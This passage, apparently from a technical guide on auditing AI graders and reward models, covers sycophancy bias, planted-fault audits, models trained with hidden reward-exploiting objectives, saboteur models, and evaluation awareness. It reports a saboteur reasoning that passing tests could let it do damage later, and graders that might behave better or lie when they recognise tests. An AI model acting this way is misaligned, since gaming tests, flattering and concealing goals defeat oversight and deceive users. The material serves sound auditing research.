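A second objection is that looking only for undeserved approval misses undeserved rejection, which can also be flattery. If a user writes "My rival wrote this and I think it's rubbish", a grader that rejects a good program may be pleasing the user just as much as one that passes a friend's bad program.

An auditor who plants only bad items will mistake a grader's greater readiness to reject for an improvement. Suppose a hostile note raises a grader's catch rate from 80% to 88% and its false rejection rate from 5% to 10%. Its d′ stays almost the same, at 2.46, while *c* falls from 0.40 to 0.05, so the grader rejects more readily but is no better at telling bad programs from good ones. If one program in ten is bad, its accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89.8%.

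To test the effect of a hostile cue, the auditor should look at the good programs that the grader passes in the neutral version. They should report the effects of friendly and hostile cues separately, since averaging them could make a grader that follows every hint look impartial.

A grader can also be harsh for reasons other than a wish to please. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked for rejections, and the assistant's claims all supported its recommendation. Graders still rejected correct recommendations, partly because they often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews cut the most affected grader's false rejections from 96% to 65%, but that grader still rejected more correct recommendations when the assistant claimed to have checked more thoroughly. An auditor who finds harshness after a hostile note should therefore try an equally detailed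 neutral note before concluding that the grader was taking the user's side.

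## Reward models: paired answers with a known better one

A reward model gives answers numbers rather than verdicts, so the auditor has to find out which kinds of answer the numbers favour.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of these choices. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

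P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Am I right?" The auditor plants two answers, a truthful one that corrects the user and a flattering one that agrees. The reward model scores the truthful answer 1.2 and the flattering one 1.9. The formula converts these scores into a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or 0.33, that a rater would choose the truthful answer.

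A reward model can learn this bias because a choice records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If raters pick the pleasant falsehood 67 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.7, whatever the raters' reasons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that a rater may find the agreeable answer kinder or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers.

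They also show that a majority preference for flattery is not enough to create the bias. Under Bradley-Terry, the average score gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, which gives lopsided choices extra weight. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer contains a dangerous falsehood. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.1, slightly in favour of the truth. An auditor should report both the share of pairs that the truthful answer wins and the average gap, because one can favour the truthful answer while the other favours the flattering one.

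### Why a pass mark does not work

A known-bad answer needs a known better answer to the same question beside it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons between answers determine the scores only up to a shift that can differ for every prompt. For example, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question about the Great Wall would leave all the comparisons unchanged. A score of 1.9 might be terrible for that question and excellent for another, so it isn't enough to plant one bad answer and check that it scores below some pass mark, though that would be simpler.

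The auditor should also score both answers after a neutral version of the question, as in the four-cell test for AI graders. Suppose the user asks whether the wall is visible from the Moon without giving an opinion, and the truthful answer scores 1.6 and the false one 0.9. The truthful answer then scores 0.7 higher without the user's opinion and 0.7 lower with it, so the opinion moved the gap by 1.4 points. If the false answer had scored higher both times, the reward model might not have learned the fact.

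The two answers should differ only in truthfulness, which is hard to arrange. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how length affected five reward models' preferences on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the padded version. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove the preference for long answers but overcorrected, and these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

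The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. People often soften corrections this way, so a model could score a confident falsehood above a polite correction even when the falsehood doesn't flatter the user. To control for this, the auditor can hedge both answers or neither.

One model should write both answers, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer the styles of particular language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also controls for any traces that rewriting leaves. It has a model rewrite an answer to add flattery, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compares the two rewrites.

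### How a small bias grows

Developers look for answers with high scores, so a reward model's slight preference among ordinary answers can become a strong one among the answers they select. The simplest example is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose one answer in ten is flattering. Truthful answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and flattering ones between 0.1 and 1.1. A random flattering answer beats a random truthful one only about 60% of the time, but selection magnifies this:

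| Answers written | Chance that the winner is flattering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 64 | 53% |

The growth is this fast because only flattering answers can score above 1, and with more attempts one of them is likely to. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same 60% win rate, the figure for 64 answers would be about 19%. The top of the range therefore matters more than the average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the rate of flattery is exactly:

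*n* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*n*−1))

Here *A* is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 otherwise, and *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when its two terms tend to rise together. With 64 answers, *U*^63 is almost zero for an answer with a middling score and about 0.53 for one at the 99th percentile, so in effect only the highest-scoring answers count.

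Training has a similar effect. In the idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose a model starts out giving the flattering answer about the Great Wall 10% of the time and the truthful one 90%. With the scores above, the flattering share rises to 18% when β is 1 and to 79% when β is 5.

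Selecting answers for high reward reduces flattery wherever the truth scores higher. Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of many questions in which the user was wrong, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-n selection made another model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, so a total over all the questions could hide both effects.

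### Tests of real reward models

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave some of the first direct evidence that human raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

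They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that 95% may be due to polished writing, because people had written the bare corrections without any supporting detail, while each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts by a language model. A fairer comparison used corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model usually scored these above the flattering answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

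Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Selecting answers with this reward model reduced two of them, but two rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against it. In another test, a model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The answer that the reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

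Benchmarks for reward models also use answers with a known ranking, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good result in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models whose scores on its benchmark range from 55.5 to 68.5. The models trained with them scored almost the same, between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of them was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score.

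Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattering phrasing, such as praising the user's "insightful question", and had three people judge each pair. People chose the flattering version about half the time. Four reward models chose it at a similar rate, though often in different pairs. Three AI graders, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI graders to avoid human bias may therefore get a stronger bias toward flattery.

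Fein and colleagues tested agreement with false claims. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sided with the user when the user was wrong | Sided with the user when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
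| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

AllenAI's 58.3% is much better evidence of deference than DeBERTa's result, even though DeBERTa looks the most sycophantic in the first column. DeBERTa also switched away from the right answer about 40% of the time when the user had suggested that very answer, so any extra text seems to disrupt its scoring. AllenAI's model almost never did this, and it would be the more worrying of the two to train with.

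### Why the bias is hard to remove

Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to long answers and removing it. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right.

Written principles do not necessarily help either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward model from choices a language model made when guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. This reward model scored separate named qualities, so the researchers could see the weight and change it. When they penalised sycophancy, the models they trained became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

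A repair can also move the problem somewhere else. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, which hadn't happened in training without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend testing a repaired reward model on the answers it selects or trains a model to produce, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. An auditor who only reruns the original planted pairs could easily miss the new fault.

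Reward models may not explain all of a model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. The models were already very sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, this training used methods such as direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a biased reward model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found that raters favoured validating answers only somewhat, and often where agreement was appropriate.

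These findings are compatible with the others, because selection and training can amplify only what a model already does. But they mean that an auditor who finds a sycophantic model can't conclude that its reward model caused the sycophancy without testing the reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

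OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a truthful answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the truthful answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. At 40%, it trails by 0.1. Changing the weights alone can reverse the ranking, so an auditor needs to score planted pairs with the combined reward as well as with each part.

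OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release. Automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a live comparison with the old version. The automatic tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

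None of the tests OpenAI required for a release specifically measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. The live comparison was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts such ratings. Planted pairs would have had an answer key that did not depend on what users liked.

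On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. The account doesn't include measurements of how sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can't tell how sensitive a test would have needed to be to catch the problem.

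### Planting a fault in a whole model

An entire model can serve as the known-bad item when testing auditors of AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, then asked teams who did not know about the fault to investigate the model.

*Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model learned 52 invented, false claims about what reward models like, such as that they rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, however inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide this. Someone who asked for a soup recipe might notice the chocolate, but would have to work out that the model added it to score well with an imagined reward model. Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded.

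Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The most important tools were ones for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

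Questioning alone may not be enough. *Split Personality Training* (2026) used a version of the model based on Llama 3.3 70B and reports that standard techniques detected none of the model's attempts to exploit the biases. *Diff Mining* instead looked at how fine-tuning had changed the model's next-word predictions. Words such as "chocolate" stood out, as did "AI", the theme that connected all the false claims.

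*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58%.

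The agent reliably noticed open flattery, which appears in ordinary replies. It found the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64 attempts when it relied on conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read records of longer automated conversations.

These success rates don't account for false accusations. Every model had a planted fault and wrong guesses were not penalized, so an agent could suspect every model of something without lowering its score. The answer key may also be unreliable for some versions of the models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified model, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be partly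 right.

A smaller exercise at Anthropic did include known-good models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

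On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them, because even the harmless models occasionally behaved oddly. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This was also an easy test, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Even so, one wrote in its reasoning that a request might be real or might be a test, and that behaving well in a test might give it more freedom to do damage later. It then correctly refused the request.

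## Can an AI evaluator recognise a planted item?

A grader that recognised planted items could judge those strictly and pass everything else, and the auditor would record a high catch rate. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They have mostly studied it in models that answer questions or carry out tasks, rather than in models that grade other people's work.

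The term covers three abilities, and a model can have one without the others:

| Ability | How researchers measure it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity differs between tests and real use | They fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to that activity | The probe may respond to the topic or style of the prompts |
| The model says it is under test | They search its reasoning and replies for such remarks, or ask it directly | It may not mention what it has noticed, and a question may put the idea in its head |
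| The model acts on this | They make a task look more or less like a test, or alter the internal activity, and compare behaviour | The change may affect behaviour for some other reason |

Researchers usually report how well a model or probe separates tests from real use as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of tests flagged against the share of real items flagged as the flagging threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

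Suppose a model gives four planted items suspicion scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five real items scores of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. There are 20 ways to pair a planted item with a real one, and the planted item has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

### Tests of frontier models

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output or was only scoring it. The suspicion score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. This score's AUC for separating the two kinds of transcript ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, so models released since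 then can probably do better.

The models' ratings depended partly on which model had written the transcript. In a separate experiment with six models, all six rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that had written a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in suspicion scores, when ideally it would have explained none. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model may never assess whether it is being tested unless someone asks it to.

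### Clues in the task and clues in the setting

A model might suspect a test because the task is strange or because the setting is unconvincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and simulated the computer's responses.

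To test the setting alone, they took records of their own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript in random order and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, roughly equivalent to an AUC of 0.62.

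The result changed when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The models could then usually tell the simulation from real use, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion does less damage if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model will be just as suspicious there. This is little help in testing for sabotage, since models rarely get such tasks in real use, but it is more useful for auditing a code reviewer, whose ordinary work already includes faulty code.

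### Format and context

Some models that seem to recognise tests are only recognising a style of writing. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on 500 conversations, and 24 of the models did better than chance at recognising tests. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research.

A follow-up experiment used 5,733 prompts in which format and context varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the conversations, fell to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

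More capable models seem to use clues beyond formatting and artificial details, such as made-up website names. In Singh and Chaudhary (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, six small models classified prompts as tests or real use and explained why. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and another 35% or so came from remembering published benchmarks or working out what the prompt was for.

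A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also edited prompts to remove the telltale wording. This changed the verdict from "test" to "real" for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48% with the larger Phi-3 Medium. But with Gemma 3, editing worked best on the middle of three sizes. Even so, if an auditor only cleans up the formatting, a capable grader will probably have other clues.

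### What models notice and what they mention

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal activity with their written output. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity within the pairs to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far the activity it produced lay along that direction.

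Heidari and colleagues' probe separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts in all six models they tested, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer (stage of processing). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention one. The probe may be detecting something other than awareness of being tested, since the benchmark prompts also differed from the real ones in topic, style and length. But when they shifted the models' internal activity toward the probe's "test" end, three of the four models they tried mentioned tests more often, so what the probe measures has some connection to testing.

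Counting such remarks can therefore mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware.

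Probes might fill this gap, but they need their own test against known answers. For such a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its reply whenever it believed it was under evaluation, and to stop discussing evaluations in words. The sign's presence or absence gave the known answer for each conversation. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of method on the model's activity before the sign appeared, but none could reliably predict the sign.

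This key may be imperfect too. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and on about 15% of real conversations. It may be a better indicator of exam-like questions than of evaluations in general. If so, some of the methods may have detected a kind of awareness that the sign doesn't capture. Either way, an auditor can't yet rely on a probe to determine whether a grader recognised a particular item.

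### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's remarks about tests seem to have little effect on what it does next. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the neurons whose activity differed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their average level for other text, mentions of tests almost disappeared. The model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, as if it had been refusing because it suspected a test.

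But refusals also fell in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. Remarks about tests explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, which suggests that the same neurons contribute to both the remarks and the refusals. The experiment doesn't show that unspoken recognition is harmless, because the intervention also weakened the internal signal associated with tests, as measured by a probe.

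Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how training on bad medical advice changed models' behaviour on unrelated questions. Two AI judges rated how much each question looked like a test. Across 30 questions about self-interest, this rating did not predict how much the answers had changed. However, the ratings averaged 6 out of 7, which may have left little room for a correlation to appear. In another condition, a model with 100 examples of harmful advice in its prompt mentioned testing on 75% of questions, compared with 11–15% normally, but its behaviour did not shift. The counts of mentions are exploratory, because Kaplan narrowed the list of search terms after seeing the data.

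Other evidence points the other way. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that altering models' internal signals of test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. Feng and colleagues object that this kind of intervention may change refusals directly, as happened with the neurons they studied. Donnelly and colleagues also cite two experiments that added or removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning. In one, these edits changed how often models acted covertly. In the other, they had at most a small effect on open models' answers.

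The effect of telling a model that it is under test is also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0%. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real. The models may have become more careful because of any statement that their answer mattered, not specifically because they were being assessed.

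### From test-takers to graders

None of these studies tested whether a model acting as a grader could recognise planted items, so applying their results to graders is an inference. Gupta and colleagues did use graders, but they told the graders what consequences their verdicts would have and did not plant any items. Li and colleagues call their models "judges", but the models only sorted transcripts into evaluations and real use. Souly and colleagues' models were research assistants, and the models in the remaining studies answered questions or requests.

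It is reasonable to expect that graders can recognise planted programs if chatbots can recognise benchmark questions, because developers use the same models for both jobs, and a planted program can also differ from a real one in format or style. But the published figures for chatbots may not apply to graders. When a chatbot has to tell a mathematics benchmark from a user's request for a recipe, the topic alone is a strong clue. A grader sees planted and real programs in the same review form, with the same instructions. Its task is more like telling real transcripts from simulated ones of the same kinds of work, which most models failed to do when Souly and colleagues tested them.

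Graders also see test-like material in their ordinary work. When a model marks exam scripts, each one comes from a test of the student. If an auditor asks the model "Is this an evaluation?", the correct answer is yes whether or not the script was planted. Asking whether somebody made the script to check the grader separates planted scripts from ordinary ones.

### The planted-or-real check

An auditor can measure this directly by showing the grader, say, 100 planted items and 100 real ones, each in a separate conversation, and asking how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that somebody planted the item to test the grader. The auditor then calculates the AUC of these ratings and reports it beside the catch rate, for example "catch rate 82%, AUC 0.57". They should do this after the audit, because asking beforehand would reveal that planted items exist.

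The auditor should ask the grader to score how suspicious each item looks, because yes-or-no answers can hide how well the grader can tell planted items from real ones. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well models understand meetings, used synthetic transcripts and checked whether they looked real. GPT-5.4 judged 50 real and 50 synthetic transcripts and labelled 59% correctly, only slightly better than guessing, because it called 91 of the 100 real. The nine it called synthetic were all synthetic. Suspicion scores could have shown whether the other 41 synthetic transcripts were mixed randomly among the real ones or clustered just below the model's threshold for calling a transcript synthetic. An auditor with a result like this should replace the nine exposed items first.

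The real items must include bad ones. Suppose every planted item and 5% of real items are faulty, and the grader gives a high suspicion score to anything with a fault. If it finds every fault, its AUC will be 0.975, even though it cannot tell a planted fault from a real one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing test transcripts with real ones. Its 30 real sessions include ten in which an AI agent misbehaved, so misbehaviour alone does not reveal a test. For a grader, the cleanest test compares planted bad items with real bad ones and, separately, planted good items with real good ones.

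(If faults are very rare in ordinary work, though, a fault is a sensible reason to suspect a test, and comparing bad items only with other bad items will not reveal this.)

The grader might also lie. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly, and denying that it recognises anything could help a grader keep passing audits. The auditor should therefore put the same question to a different model, and should also train an ordinary text classifier on some of the items and test it on the rest. Planted items that come from the same original should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may just remember the original. If the classifier separates the items easily and the grader scores 0.5, the items contain clues that the grader either misses or doesn't report.

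Whether an evaluator recognised a planted item should be scored on its own. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used AI judges to rate how far other models' transcripts showed awareness of a test. The judges agreed better with a human rater when they scored only test awareness. When they scored forty qualities at once, they rated awareness about one point too low on a ten-point scale.

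An auditor can test the check on cases where the answer is obvious. Kaplan tests the measuring method by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. An auditor can similarly split real items at random into two groups and label one as planted. The AUC should be near 0.5, although with 100 items in each group, chance alone will produce values from about 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of trials. The auditor can also add an obvious clue, such as a file named "audit_sample", to confirm that the AUC rises. If it doesn't, a low AUC in the real audit is little evidence that the evaluator can't recognise planted items.

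### Making planted items harder to recognise

The most promising method is to start from real work. Souly and colleagues brought recognition close to chance by re-running tasks that their co-workers had actually done. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* goes further by continuing real sessions from where they left off. It measures the loss of realism by comparing how realistic each session looks before and after the artificial part begins. For a code reviewer, the auditor could resubmit faulty code that the team once merged and later had to repair, with its original description. If the repair is public, or the reviewer can search the project's history, the auditor will have to choose a different example.

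Planted items should also match real ones in formatting, file names, length and the usual spelling mistakes. Houston's analysts spotted false cases by their overly neat handwriting. People who correctly identified OSynth's synthetic meetings mentioned similar faults, including unusually explicit agendas, clean changes of topic and almost nobody talking over anyone else.

The author of a planted item matters as well as its layout. If a company's developers write code with Claude and the auditor has GPT-5.5 insert the faults, the grader may be able to tell which model wrote what. Replacing only the end of an item may not remove the original author's influence. When Li and colleagues had models replace up to the last nine messages of real conversations with their own, the original author still affected the suspicion scores about as much as before. So the auditor should have planted items written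 by the same model or people that produce the ordinary work.

An auditor should use each planted item only once. Workers on labelling platforms can find gold questions by noticing which ones repeat, and a grader that keeps notes between reviews could do the same. Even if a grader has no memory, its next version may encounter old items in training if the developer uses past conversations or published tests. The larger models in Singh and Chaudhary's study already gave memory of known benchmarks as a reason for suspecting a test. An auditor who publishes planted items so that others can check the answer key will therefore need new ones.

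### What the AUC does to the catch rate

If the AUC is high, the catch rate describes how the grader behaves under test. For example, a catch rate of 82% with an AUC of 0.93 means that the grader rejected 82% of bad programs that it could probably have recognised as planted, but the auditor can't conclude that it rejects 82% of bad programs in ordinary review.

As with those samples, a poor result is more informative than a good one, unless the grader deliberately underperforms in tests. That seems unlikely for a grader that benefits from passing audits.

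A high AUC doesn't prove that recognition changed any verdicts, since the grader may not have considered whether it was being tested until the auditor asked. The auditor can look for an effect by dividing the planted items by suspicion score. Suppose the grader rejected 90 of the 100 most suspicious items and 60 of the 100 least suspicious. The 60% rate may be closer to its ordinary performance. But crude faults are easier to catch and also look more artificial, so the same gap could appear in a grader that never considered whether it was being tested.

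Matched pairs deal with this problem by keeping the fault the same. The auditor can submit each bad program with no notice, with the notice "This is a test of your grading", and with the notice "This is a live review". The live notice is necessary because Nayan and colleagues found that models became more cautious after either kind of statement. If the catch rate is 70% with no notice, 80% with the test notice and 79% with the live notice, the grader is probably responding to the reminder that its verdict matters. If the rate rises to 80% with the test notice but stays at 70% with the live notice, the grader is probably trying harder when it knows it is being tested, so its catch rate on recognisable items overstates its usual performance. A grader that had already recognised every item would show no difference, so this experiment works best on the items with the lowest suspicion scores.

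A useful check is to discard the runs in which the grader mentions a test and report the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of its 15 models, and removing those runs showed that they did not explain its main result. But the grader may still have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs without mentioning it, as the figures for Opus 4.6 suggest.

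Sometimes an auditor should conclude that the audit has failed. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. An auditor whose planted items can be told apart from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95 is in a similar position, and should make better items before vouching for the grader's ordinary work.

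## How many items to plant, and how to read the result

The more bad items an auditor plants, the more precisely they can measure the catch rate. But planting also makes bad items more common in the evaluator's work, and people miss fewer faults when faults are common, so the audit itself can raise the catch rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists study this by asking people to search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same "low-prevalence effect" in searches for road hazards and for signs of disease in medical images.

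People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so making an item ten times as common raised its detection rate by about the same number of percentage points, whatever its starting frequency.

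People who expect to find nothing may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed targets mainly to wandering attention.

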